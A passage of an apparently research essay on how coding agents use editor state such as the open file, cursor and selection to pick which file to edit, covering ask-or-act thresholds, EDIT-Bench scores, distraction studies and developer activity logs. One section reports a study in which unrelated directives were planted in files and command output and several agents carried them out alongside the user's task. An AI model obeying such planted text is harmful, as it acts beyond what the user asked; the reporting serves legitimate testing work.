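independent sources. Three sources count as three when the correlation is 0, as 1.5 when it is 0.5, and as one when it is 1. Editor state doesn't consist of measurements with normal errors, so the formula is only a rough guide here. But it suggests how far wrong the agent has to be. With ratios of 3, the three items can overturn a 9-to-1 lead only if they are worth more than two independent ones, because 3 × 3 is 9. By the formula, this would need a correlation below 0.25. Three records of one click have a correlation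 close to 1.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested such an instruction on four models. Each model estimated the probability of a hidden fact from two sources that made three reports each. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly one source's reports depended on each other. As that dependence rose from none to complete, the correct weight of three agreeing reports fell from 3 to 1.

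When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their estimates got worse because they discarded real evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates also got worse with independent reports, but improved when the reports were copies. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on both the model and whether the reports are independent or copied.

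A single click can produce several items about the same file, which is a reason to remove duplicates in the harness instead of asking the model to discount them. The people who write the harness know which items come from the same click, so they can send one line about the file instead of three. Telling the model to count each file once could also make it ignore real differences, such as the one between a file the user glanced at and a file the user edited and selected text in.

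*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports signs that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. It also finds that models adopt an outside source's error more often when the error matches an answer they already find plausible. Having staging_config.py open is therefore especially likely to mislead the agent, because the request could plausibly apply to that file. The agent would probably have ignored an open file unrelated to the request, such as an image of the company logo.

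### When to edit and when to ask

A lead of 3 to 1 makes the agent 75% confident in refund.py. Whether that is enough depends on the cost of a mistake. Let c be the cost of asking the user a question, w the cost of a wrong edit, and p the agent's confidence in its best guess. Editing straight away has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w. Asking costs c, if the answer settles the matter. So the agent should edit without asking only when

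p > 1 − c/w

Suppose a question takes one minute of the user's time and a wrong edit takes ten minutes to find and undo. The agent should then edit without asking only if it is more than 90% confident in its guess (1 − 1/10). At 75% confidence, editing without asking would take 2.5 minutes of the user's time on average, more than a question would, so the agent should ask.

An agent that double-counts would also ask, since it is 75% confident in staging_config.py, and the user's answer would correct it. The error does harm when a wrong edit would waste so little time that the agent doesn't ask. At three minutes, for example, the confidence needed to edit without asking falls to about 67%, so the agent that counts correctly edits refund.py and the one that double-counts edits staging_config.py.

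An agent needs much less confidence to read a file than to change it. If opening the wrong file wastes three seconds, or 0.05 minutes, then c/w is 20 and the threshold is far below zero, so the agent should read the file however unsure it is. The contents may also show which file the user meant. If staging_config.py already has a complete logging section and refund.py has no log statements, the request fits refund.py better. Files that hold passwords or other secrets are an exception, because reading them can do harm.

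A wrong edit does more harm the later the user notices it. If an unattended run ends with five changed files and takes half an hour to clean up, the confidence threshold for editing rises to about 97%. If the user approves each edit in a side-by-side view, rejecting a bad one takes seconds, so the agent can reasonably propose edits on much weaker evidence.

This rule is a special case of one that Eric Horvitz set out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for software that offers help under uncertainty. His example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut used its text to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment without asking.

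To find the expected value of acting, Horvitz weighted the value of each outcome by its probability. If p is now the probability that the user wants the service, then

expected value of acting = p × V(wanted) + (1 − p) × V(unwanted)

where V(wanted) is the value of acting when the user wants the service and V(unwanted) the value of acting when the user doesn't. Doing nothing and asking have similar formulas. On a graph with the probability along the bottom, each option is a straight line, and the best choice at any point is the highest line. In the typical case, the program should do nothing at low probabilities, ask in the middle range and act at high ones. If a correct edit has a value of 0, a wrong edit −w and a question −c, the lines for asking and acting cross at 1 − c/w.

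LookOut also used the active window more cautiously than a coding agent might. It analyzed the message the user had open, but estimated what the user wanted from the message's text. An agent that has only the path of staging_config.py can't make that kind of estimate until it reads the file.

Doing nothing is often the right response when an agent is unsure of the scope of a request, but rarely when it is unsure of the target. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the user also wants logging in invoice.py, which they viewed recently. Suppose too that an unwanted change wastes ten minutes, a question takes one minute, and leaving out a wanted change wastes four minutes. The agent should then leave invoice.py alone if the probability that the user wants the change is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 90%, and make the change only if it is above 90%.

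Horvitz recommended "doing less" under uncertainty, but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at a suitable week and let the user take over. A coding agent can similarly add logging to refund.py and mention that it left invoice.py unchanged.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents based on language models. The agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. In the refund.py case, a question would take one minute and avoid an expected loss of 2.5 minutes, for a net gain of 1.5 minutes.

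More recent work questions two simplifications in this calculation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can also correct an agent after it acts. If the agent can undo its edit at once, and typing "no, in refund.py" takes no longer than answering a question, it may be better to act first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person responsible for several tasks at once. The agent can search further to save that person's attention for the other tasks, or keep working while it waits for an answer. The downside of asking therefore depends on how busy the user is and what else the agent can do.

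### Whether models reason this way

One objection is that language models don't calculate likelihood ratios before they edit a file, and users don't tell them how much harm a wrong edit does. Horvitz gave a partial answer in 1999. A system doesn't have to compute expected values, because its designers or users can set the thresholds directly, and any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a wrong action is compared with a question. An agent's behavior implies the same kind of judgment. If an agent asks when it is 60% sure and edits when it is 75% sure, it acts as if a question were somewhere between 25% and 40% as bad as a wrong edit. A developer who loses ten minutes to each wrong edit, and can answer a question in less than two and a half minutes, can conclude that this agent asks too rarely without knowing how the model decides.

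There is also evidence that some models can do the calculation when the prompt supplies the figures. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated errors in estimating probabilities from errors in choosing actions. They showed models a set of past cases with yes-or-no features and outcomes, and asked them to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case and, separately, to choose an action under stated costs. In tasks with at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made the best choice at every threshold. With more features, models that had been perfect on the simple tasks began to make worse choices, mainly because their probability estimates were wrong.

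GPT-5.5 did worse with reasoning turned off. Even when the researchers gave it the probabilities, its choices matched them only 87% to 90% of the time. An agent that answers quickly may pick the wrong action even when it has judged the evidence correctly. But extra reasoning doesn't guarantee caution, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for clarification less often as they put in more effort.

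Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task closer to working out what a user wants. A small open model, Gemma 2 9B, recommended one of three flights in each of five rounds and learned after each round which flight the user preferred. Before training, it agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 69% after training on the user's true choices and to 84% after training on the ideal assistant's recommendations.

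The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of the model that had learned from the ideal assistant. When they altered those estimates, the model's recommendations partly changed to match. So at least one language model represents something like probabilities about a user and uses them to some extent.

The training result may matter for coding agents because a record of which file a user wanted on one occasion doesn't show how strong the evidence was at the time. In the refund.py case, one user in four would want staging_config.py, and an agent trained on that user's answer could learn to rely too much on the open tab. The ideal assistant's recommendations reflect the evidence available at each point, which may be why the model learned more from them.

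These experiments gave the models clearer evidence than a coding agent gets. Sun and colleagues stated the costs, and the flight task had three options and a user with fixed preferences. An ordinary coding prompt doesn't include how often users leave an irrelevant file in the active tab, or how long this user would need to undo a mistake. Even a model that reasons perfectly can still choose the wrong file if it misjudges how strongly the open tab indicates what the user wants.

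Researchers can test for double counting without knowing how a model reasons. They can give it the same conversation and active file twice, once with the active file repeated in a list of recently viewed files and once without the repeat. If the prompt already states which file is active and when the user opened it, the repeated entry adds no information and shouldn't change which file the model edits.

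## Experiments that add or remove the selection and the cursor

Researchers can test how editor state affects a coding model by repeating the same request and changing only the information the model receives about the screen. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with the highlighted code and the cursor position, using requests that developers had typed during their own work.

### From real requests to test problems

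Chi and colleagues released a VS Code extension that imitates the editing features of Copilot and Cursor. A user highlights some code and types an instruction, two models each propose an edit, and the user accepts one or rejects both. The extension recorded the instruction, the file, the highlight and the cursor position, unless the user's privacy settings prevented it. The 458 users got free access to the models instead of payment. They accepted 2,672 edits.

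The researchers kept only the Python and JavaScript requests and removed near-duplicates, trivial changes and purely stylistic ones, which left about 470. They managed to write tests for 109 of these. They used GPT-4o to translate the problems so that each existed in English, Russian, Chinese, Polish and Spanish, for a total of 540.

The instructions are often short and depend on the surrounding code. One is "do not use R style, use python style", and another is a pasted error message. The median highlight is 138 tokens long, in files that are typically about 4,500 tokens, so a highlight usually narrows the request to a few percent of the file.

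A missing highlight can also be informative. One user typed only "remove" without highlighting anything. The extension can't delete code that isn't highlighted, so the user can't have wanted a deletion. The file contained faulty functions called remove_vertex and remove_edge, and the researchers concluded that the user wanted working versions of them.

Five experienced programmers wrote unit tests, which run the edited code and check its results. A model solves a problem if its first attempt passes every test. The programmers worked out what the user wanted from the instruction, the file, the highlight and the cursor position, and dropped any problem that was still too ambiguous. The way they built the benchmark is therefore part of why the highlight is good evidence of intent.

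### Seven models and three prompts

Chi and colleagues tested the best model from each of seven families on three versions of each prompt. The first contained the whole file and the instruction, the second added the highlighted code, and the third also gave the cursor's line and column. The table shows the percentage of the 540 problems that each model solved with each version, and how many percentage points the second and third scores differ from the first. The models that gained most from the highlight come first.

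| Model | Code only | With highlight | With highlight and cursor | Change with highlight | Change with highlight and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 52.96 | 56.48 | 44.81 | +3.52 | −8.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.48 | 54.26 | 52.78 | +2.78 | +1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.41 | 64.81 | 64.26 | +2.40 | +1.85 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.63 | 56.48 | 58.15 | +1.85 | +3.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.59 | 52.96 | 56.30 | +0.37 | +3.71 |
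| Qwen3-Coder | 56.48 | 53.89 | 53.89 | −2.59 | −2.59 |
| o3-mini | 60.00 | 56.30 | 55.19 | −3.70 | −4.81 |

The highlight helped five of the seven models, but the average gain across all seven was only 0.7 points. Adding the cursor to the highlight raised two scores, lowered four and left one unchanged. The average fell by 1.4 points, entirely because of GLM-4.6, as the other six models gained 0.3 points on average.

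Unlike the first prompt, the highlight prompt describes the highlighted code as the section "to be changed" and tells the model to change only that section. The experiment therefore tests a highlight combined with an explicit instruction about scope. When an editor attaches a highlight automatically, the model may get no such instruction. The instruction could also hurt results when a correct edit requires a change elsewhere, such as an import at the top of the file, which may be why two models did worse.

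### How much could be chance

Claude Sonnet 4's gain of 2.40 points equals 13 of 540 problems, but the problems aren't independent because they are five versions each of the 108 core problems that Chi and colleagues list on their leaderboard. A model that can't fix a function when the instruction is in English will probably also fail when it is in Polish. If the model always passed or failed all five versions together, the gain would amount to fewer than three distinct problems.

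In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) measured how much results vary between identical runs. He ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 70 bug-fixing tasks, with the same prompts and at temperature 0, which should make a model's output most repeatable. The outcome differed between runs on six tasks, or about 9%.

If the models in EDIT-Bench varied as much, about nine of the 108 core problems would change outcome between two identical runs. Some would change from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, so the net difference would typically be about three problems, or 2.8 points. This assumes that all five translations of a problem change together. If each varied independently, the typical difference would be about 1.3 points. The highlight changed no model's score by more than 3.7 points, so several of these effects could be noise. Five of the seven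 models improved with the highlight, but this isn't strong evidence that it helps, since seven coin tosses give at least five heads 23% of the time.

GLM-4.6 is the exception. Its score fell by 11.67 points, or 63 problems, when the prompt included the cursor position. That drop is far too large for this kind of variation to explain. The score alone doesn't show whether the cursor position misled the model or the new prompt disrupted its output in some other way.

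The choice of problems also affects the scores more than the highlight does. On the leaderboard, o3-mini solves 62.96% of the core problems but 56.30% of the full set, which includes translations.

### What a well-placed highlight can't show

All the models in the table date from 2025. A copy of the leaderboard from January 2026 lists no newer models and gives only one score per model and problem set, so it doesn't show whether recent models make better use of a highlight. Chi and colleagues also published a version at a 2026 conference. It has 545 problems and three models above 60%, compared with 540 problems and one such model in the earlier version.

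A newer model would still face the same kind of problem. Each task concerns one file, so a model can't edit the wrong file. The user generally made the highlight for that request, whereas an agent in an editor may receive a highlight left over from earlier work. The problems also come from requests where the user accepted an edit. Users rejected both edits in about 15% of the comparisons, and some of those may be the cases where the models misread the user most badly.

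In *SAFEdit*, Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues (2026) repeated the three conditions with agents built on GPT-4.1, using 89 of the problems in five languages. A single agent solved 64.0% of the English problems with code only, and 61.8% with either the highlight alone or the highlight and cursor, a difference of two problems. A system of three agents, which planned, edited and tested in turn, scored 70.5% in all three conditions. In every language, both systems did at least as well with code only as with the highlight. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that success fell steadily as the agents got less context.

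These agents could run the tests and retry up to three times. An agent that edits the wrong function can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, so it needs the highlight less. Users often ask for changes that no existing test covers, and then the agent gets no such warning.

The value of the cursor and selection may also depend on the model. In a related experiment, *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* found that removing cursor and selection events from recorded developer activity hurt the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly helped the weaker MiniMax-M2.5.

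### Irrelevant material in prompts

None of these experiments shows what happens when editor state points to the wrong place. The nearest evidence comes from studies that deliberately add irrelevant material to a prompt. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant facts to grade-school math problems, and models that could solve the original problems began to fail, as *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

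Later models did better, but irrelevant context still distracted them. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Grok-3-Beta got 43% of the reasoning steps right on problems with one irrelevant item and 19% on problems with fifteen. As the number of irrelevant items grew, errors increased faster on problems that needed more steps.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of irrelevant text across eleven sets of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 with clean prompts, 70.8 with a random document added, and 62.5 with an unrelated chat. It averaged 48.0 with a "hard negative", a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. On a retail task that required tool use, its score fell from 74.8 to 70.4 with the random document and to 25.2 with the hard negative.

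For a coding agent, an obviously unrelated open file resembles the random document, while a file with a similar name, or one where the edit could plausibly go, such as staging_config.py, resembles the hard negative. Lee and colleagues also found that giving a model tools and several planning steps improved performance on clean prompts but worsened it on noisy ones, because early mistakes carried over into later steps.

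Niu and colleagues looked inside small open models to see how this happens. They found that a word becomes more likely in a model's output simply because it appeared in the prompt, even if it was chosen at random. Such words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and mentioning one could multiply its probability by 10 to 100. If coding agents have the same tendency, listing staging_config.py in the prompt would make an agent somewhat more likely to write that name when a tool call needs a path.

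*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite side of this effect, the loss of support for the right answer. In its example, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts the odds of that answer to about a third if the other scores stay the same. The single word "Calculator" lowers the score by only 0.2, and "The capital of France is Paris" raises it by 1.8.

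The sentence about France makes clear what kind of answer is wanted, even though it doesn't contain the answer. Niu and colleagues saw the same benefit when they asked a model to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Given only that prompt, the model favored "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russia's main language it favored "Spanish". Similarly, an open audit_log.py could help an agent write log messages in the project's style, even when that file isn't the target.

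Studies with code are more reassuring. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) added an irrelevant snippet to long prompts that contained questions about code. Larger models mostly handled it well, although at 128,000 tokens scores tended to fall when the snippet came at the end. Position may also matter for editor state, since OpenAI's Codex puts the list of open files directly before the user's request.

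*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that fix reported bugs in Python projects. Adding code that a search model had judged relevant cut the number of reading and searching commands by 18% to 34% for the Qwen models, but did not measurably increase the number of bugs fixed. Adding the same amount of random code left the agents' searching essentially unchanged. This is some evidence that agents can disregard code unrelated to the task, but the comparison counted searches, not edits to the wrong file.

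### When a path looks like an instruction

Unlike the distracting passages in most of these studies, a file path has almost no content that could confuse the model's reasoning. But an agent has to choose a file before it can edit anything, and if the user hasn't named one, the agent can use a path that is already in the prompt.

An exploratory test by Yang and colleagues suggests how strongly a location alone can steer an agent. They took 71 runs in which the agent's first command hadn't named a file that the correct fix changes, and continued each run with different additions to the prompt. The next command named such a file 57% of the time with nothing added, 74% with a list of likely locations, and 75% with the code at those locations. The locations came from a search based on the bug report, so they were often right. A wrong location from the user's screen might steer an agent just as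 strongly, but the researchers didn't test that.

Agents also sometimes treat text they come across as an instruction. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) moved a necessary detail from each of 89 command-line tasks into a file or command output that the agent would probably see. Next to it they put an unrelated instruction. In a database repair task, for example, the instruction was to save the operating system's kernel version to a file.

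A good agent would use the detail and ignore the directive. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of the directives it saw, GPT-5.5 27% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%. The agents often completed the user's task and also did the extra work. They were more likely to follow directives that resembled the task. MiniMax-M2.7 ignored 88% of unrelated directives but only 50% of those closely tailored to the task.

An open file is a weaker signal than these directives because it doesn't tell the agent to do anything, but it is harder to dismiss. In the database task, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the directive on the grounds that it hadn't come from the user. That reasoning doesn't apply to staging_config.py, because the user did open the file, and some harnesses put its path in the same message as the request.

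In the forum thread *Agent receives unrelated “focused file / recently viewed” context without chat isolation*, Cursor's staff confirmed that the model is told the focused file may be irrelevant, and said that it can still give that file too much weight. They didn't say how often this happens.

### A test with a misleading open file

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to keep the request fixed and change only which file is open. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Each task would need a code repository, a conversation that makes the target clear to a careful reader, and a short request that doesn't name a file, such as "now add logging". Researchers would run the agent under four conditions, with either the target file, an unrelated file, a file with a similar name, or no file open.

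The repository would contain all the files in every condition, so that only the editor state changes. The unrelated file should be one where the edit could plausibly go, such as staging_config.py. The similar file could be refund_old.py. *DuMateBench* (2026) provides a precedent for this condition. It tests agents in realistic workspaces, some of which contain similarly named files with different contents.

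The main measure would be how much opening a file increases edits to it:

pull of a file = P(agent edits it | it is open) − P(agent edits it | no file is open)

The subtraction matters because agents sometimes edit the wrong file for reasons unrelated to the screen, such as misdiagnosing a bug. The table shows invented results for one set of tasks. In the remaining runs, the agent asks a question or edits something else.

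| Open file | Edits refund.py (the target) | Edits staging_config.py | Edits refund_old.py |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2% | 3% |
| refund.py | 92% | 1% | 2% |
| staging_config.py | 70% | 14% | 2% |
| refund_old.py | 62% | 2% | 20% |

In the table, staging_config.py has a pull of 12 points and refund_old.py has a pull of 17. Editor state also helps when the target is open, raising correct edits from 80% to 92%. Whether sending the open file helps overall depends on how often it is the target. If the open file is always either the target or an unrelated file, sending it gains 12 points when it is the target and loses 10 when it is unrelated. Sending it therefore helps on average if the target is open more than 45% of the time (10/22).

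The number of distinct tasks would matter more than the number of runs. Researchers would need roughly 80 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong edits from 2% to 14% at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly 600 to detect a rise from 2% to 5%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which tested written project guides with two agents on 17 tasks, similarly estimated that ruling out a 10-point effect would take about 120 tasks. Repeating each task several times would reduce the random variation that Sam-Bodden measured, but translating the same tasks into other languages would add little.

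Researchers could then vary the wording around the path, using no label, "current file", or a warning that the file may be irrelevant. They could also add a version in which the user names refund.py. If staging_config.py still influenced the agent in that version, the agent would be ignoring the user's words, which is worse than guessing wrongly about an ambiguous request. Researchers would need to count separately the cases where the agent edits the open file as well as the target, because these are errors of scope.

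The test should also record which files the agent reads before it edits. An agent that edits staging_config.py without reading refund.py has relied on the open tab to choose which file to edit, and the final code alone wouldn't show this.

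## What recordings of developers at work show

The result in the refund.py example depended mostly on an invented figure, a 30% chance that staging_config.py would be in front even when the user wanted refund.py changed. Recordings of developers at work give a rough idea of how often the file in front is not the one the user wants changed. They also help show whether an agent would benefit from knowing what the user did over the last few minutes, as well as what is on the screen now.

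The largest recording comes from *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, published in May 2026. The researchers paid 1,246 experienced developers to run a VS Code extension that logged their activity for three days while they worked on their own projects. The logs contain about 4.63 million operations, or roughly 1,240 per developer per day.

Moving the cursor and selecting text made up about 40% of the operations, and switching views about 13%. The average developer therefore switched views around 160 times a day, or once every three minutes over eight hours. Developers tended to act in quick bursts, with operations about a tenth of a second apart, and then pause for tens of seconds, so the switches weren't evenly spaced. A harness that reads the editor during a burst may pick up a file the developer is only passing through.

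### A login crash in auth.js

One of the recorded developers was fixing a login function that crashed when a value was missing. The table groups the 16 recorded steps and adds the file that would have been active after each.

| Steps | What the developer did | Active file |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Opened auth.js, went to the function handleLogin(), set a breakpoint on line 42 and started the program | auth.js |
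| 5 | Opened config.js | config.js |
| 6 | Opened README.md | README.md |
| 7 | Went back to auth.js | auth.js |
| 8 | Looked at getUser() in userService.js | userService.js |
| 9–12 | Went back to auth.js, added a check for the missing value, undid it, and added a check with a fallback | auth.js |
| 13–16 | Ran the tests, selected the output showing one failure, fixed the remaining case and ran the tests again | auth.js |

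If, after step 6, the developer had asked an agent to "add a check for the missing value", a snapshot of the editor would have shown README.md as the active file. Gemini CLI, which sorts files by when the user last focused them, would have listed README.md first, config.js second and auth.js last.

An agent would probably not put the check in README.md. But one step earlier, the active file was config.js, where the check might look more plausible. A history of the developer's actions would have helped in both cases, because it would have included the breakpoint in handleLogin() and the program run that followed. People set breakpoints where they suspect a problem, so this one is much better evidence of where the check belongs than the active file.

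The active tab is still of some use here, since the developer had auth.js in front after 13 of the 16 steps. The three exceptions were all among the nine steps before the first edit. This suggests that the tab is least reliable while a developer is still looking for the cause of a problem, which may also be when they are most likely to ask for help. But this is a single trace, and the researchers chose it to illustrate irrelevant browsing, so other sessions may have fewer detours.

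### Predicting intent without a request

The logs don't record what the developers wanted, so the researchers had to infer it. They had a language model go through the logs 50 operations at a time, mark where each thing the developer was trying to do began and ended, and describe it. They kept the stretches that contained substantial edits or a request to an AI assistant, and had a language model check that each description fitted the activity. Two experts then corrected inaccurate descriptions and restored good examples that the filter had removed.

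The result is a benchmark called ProCodeBench, with 5,492 examples. A model receives the operations leading up to a point in the recording and predicts what the developer intends to do. A separate language model judges whether the prediction means the same thing as the description. The published test scores cover 759 examples.

Among models that saw only the developer's activity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 103 correct predictions (13.57%). GPT-5.4 scored only 6.59% on the same information, but 35.57% as part of A-RAG, an agent that can search the code repository. Three other models scored between 15% and 17% in the same agent, roughly double their scores without it. The agents made an average of 23 tool calls per prediction, which made them slow and expensive to use. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

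The model has to describe a whole piece of work that the developer hasn't mentioned. A prediction that names the right file but the wrong change counts as a failure, so the 13.57% score doesn't measure how often editor state points to the right file. A user who types "now add logging" has said what kind of change they want, and the agent mainly has to work out where it goes. Using editor state to interpret a request, as the models in EDIT-Bench did, is therefore much easier than predicting the request.

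The labels are also uncertain, because the developers didn't confirm them and, as the researchers acknowledge, intent can't be observed directly. If a developer opened config.js to change a setting and then decided against it, the label would probably describe the work they did afterward.

The researchers also had a language model invent a matching trace for each real one. In their example of an invented trace, the developer opens api.js, adds code that retries a failed request, opens the test file, adds a test and runs it. The developer takes no detours and edits every file they open. A model trained on many traces like this might learn to treat an open file as one to change.

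Training on the invented traces alone lowered the scores of three small models, though only by about four or five examples each. Qwen-3-8B fell from 2.53% to 1.97%. Training on real traces raised its score to 5.84%, and training on invented traces followed by real ones raised it to 7.63%. The researchers didn't test whether beliefs about open files contributed to these changes. Still, anyone who trains an agent on simulated users should check that those users sometimes open files for no good reason.

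### What edits, views and cursor movements add

The researchers then removed one kind of activity at a time from the traces and repeated the test. The table shows how many correct predictions were gained or lost out of 759, calculated from their percentages.

| Activity removed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (103 correct with everything) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (87 correct) | MiniMax-M2.5 (21 correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
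| Edits | −71 | −63 | −16 |
| Terminal commands | −13 | −12 | −3 |
| View switches | −8 | −6 | +2 |
| Cursor movements and selections | −6 | −2 | +3 |
| Copying and pasting | −4 | −2 | +1 |
| Requests to a coding agent | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Removing the edits lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 9.35 percentage points, removing the view switches lowered it by 1.05, and removing the cursor events lowered it by 0.79. The researchers conclude that stronger models can use navigation and selection as extra context, while weaker ones may treat them as noise. The table is consistent with that conclusion, but the last two drops amount to only eight and six examples, which is too few to establish it.

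In the other published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 103 examples right with one attempt at each and 164 with three, so its answers vary a lot between attempts. If the attempts are independent, this implies that at least 60 or so examples would change outcome between two identical runs, and the number of correct answers would typically differ by about eight. The loss of 71 examples without edits is far too large to be explained by chance.

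The experiment also measures only what each kind of activity adds to the others. An edit record includes the file's path and the surrounding code, so it shows where the developer has been working even when the view switches are removed. Views might matter more to an agent that receives no edits. The choice of examples may also have favored edits, since the researchers looked for stretches of work with substantial code changes.

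Even so, the files a user has recently changed are probably a better clue to what they want than the files they have recently looked at. Gemini CLI's list doesn't record this difference. But edits can also mislead an agent. In the study's retry example, the developer wrote the new decorator in utils.py but next wanted to apply it in other modules. An agent that went to the most heavily edited file would have stayed in utils.py.

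Records of activity can be useful even when they don't show which file the user means. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that used typing speed, file navigation and similar measures to predict whether a developer would accept an autocomplete suggestion. The filter stopped about 35% of requests to the language model, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

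The filter can't explain the whole rise. Even if developers would have rejected every suggestion it blocked, the rate would have risen only to about 28%. The comparison covered two periods of use by nine active developers, whose work or habits may also have changed. The filter only controlled whether a suggestion was made.

### Mylar and fading interest

Long before coding agents existed, researchers used developers' activity to guess which code mattered to them. *Mylar* (Kersten and Murphy, 2005) describes an extension for the Eclipse IDE that gave each piece of code an interest score. Selecting a class or method added 1 to its score and took 0.1 off the score of everything else. Each keystroke in that code added 0.1 to its score. Mylar, later renamed Mylyn, could hide code with a negative score, so that the file list showed only what the developer was working with.

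Six senior programmers at IBM used Mylar for a week and kept diaries. They all said that its scores matched their work, but they also reported that the display filled with irrelevant code when they explored some by accident or stepped through a program in the debugger. Two of them asked for a "silent activity" mode that would let them look at something without Mylar counting it. A coding agent could offer the same option to a user who only wants to glance at staging_config.py.

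Mylar also couldn't tell when a programmer had moved on to a different task. In a redesigned version, the programmer therefore marks one task as active, and Mylar keeps separate scores for each task. Kersten and Murphy, in *Using Task Context to Improve Programmer Productivity* (2006), define the score as

interest = (sum of the weights of all events on the element) − d × (number of events since the first of them)

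An event is any recorded action, and events on other elements count toward the second term. The constant d sets how fast interest fades. If the score is below zero when the programmer returns to the element, it resets to the weight of the new event.

In the paper's example, a selection has a weight of 1, an edit has a weight of 2, and d is 0.1. A programmer selects a class once and edits it once, for a total of 3. By then 15 events have followed the first one, so the class loses 1.5 and its score is 1.5. After 30 more events elsewhere, its score is −1.5 and Mylar hides it.

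In the refund.py case, suppose the user has selected code in refund.py 20 times and edited it 10 times, and then clicks on staging_config.py. With the same weights, refund.py scores 20 × 1 + 10 × 2 − 30 × 0.1 = 37, and staging_config.py scores about 1. Unlike Gemini CLI, a harness that ranked open tabs this way would put refund.py first.

However, a score based on history adjusts slowly when the user really does change tasks. If the user had opened staging_config.py to start new work there, they would have to edit it 18 times before its score caught up with that of refund.py. It therefore helps if the user says which task is active. Programmers who used Mylar switched tasks an average of 2.3 times per hour of active work. Starting a new chat with an agent is a similar signal, but Cursor's list of recently viewed files reportedly carries over from one chat to the next.

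Kersten and Murphy tested the redesigned version of Mylar in a four-month field study. Of the 99 people who signed up, 16 used it enough to be included in the analysis. The main measure was the edit ratio, the number of edits divided by the number of selections. They expected a programmer who finds the right code quickly to select less and edit more. The ratio rose for 13 of the 16 programmers after they started using Mylar. The median change across the group was about 36%, and the overall improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

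The study had no control group, the participants were volunteers who wanted to try the tool, and their tasks may have differed between the two periods. Still, the result is some evidence that a simple record of past activity can identify useful code, at least when the programmer says which task they are working on.

About 84% of the programmers' selections were of code that already had a positive score in Mylar, and 2% were of code whose score had fallen below zero. Developers evidently keep returning to a small part of a project. But Mylar could hide low-scoring code, which made it harder to select, so the tool itself partly accounts for the 84%. The figure also measures what people looked at next, which may not be what they wanted to change.

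The scores suited some programmers better than others. Two of the 16 used the "Make Less Interesting" command more than 200 times each, and the others never did. Some users may likewise be willing to correct a coding agent's guess about what they are doing, but a design that relies on such corrections probably wouldn't work for most people.

### Files developers open but don't change

In *Improving Program Comprehension and Recommendation Systems Using Developers' Context*, Soh (2015) matched 1,028 Mylyn recordings, which developers on four open-source projects had attached to bug reports, with the resulting code changes. On average, about 62% of the files a developer touched during a task weren't part of the final change. The median was about 74%.

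Soh notes that some of these files help developers understand the program, and that developers open others by accident. The recordings don't show which are which. The distinction hardly matters when an agent is choosing which file to edit, because the user doesn't want either kind changed. It matters more when the agent is choosing what to read, because a file that helped the user understand the problem may also help the agent.

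Soh's 62% counts every file once, however briefly it was open. If developers spend most of their time in the files they change, the active tab is a better guide than that figure suggests. In the auth.js trace, the developer didn't change three of the four files they opened (75%), yet the right file was in the active tab after 81% of the steps. A list of recently viewed files is closer to Soh's count because it also ignores how long each file was open.

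In the laboratory study *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) analyzed screen recordings of ten experienced Java developers who had 70 minutes to fix bugs and add features in a small drawing program. About 88% of their searches led to nothing they used later in the task. They spent an average of 25 minutes, or about 36% of their working time, looking at irrelevant code.

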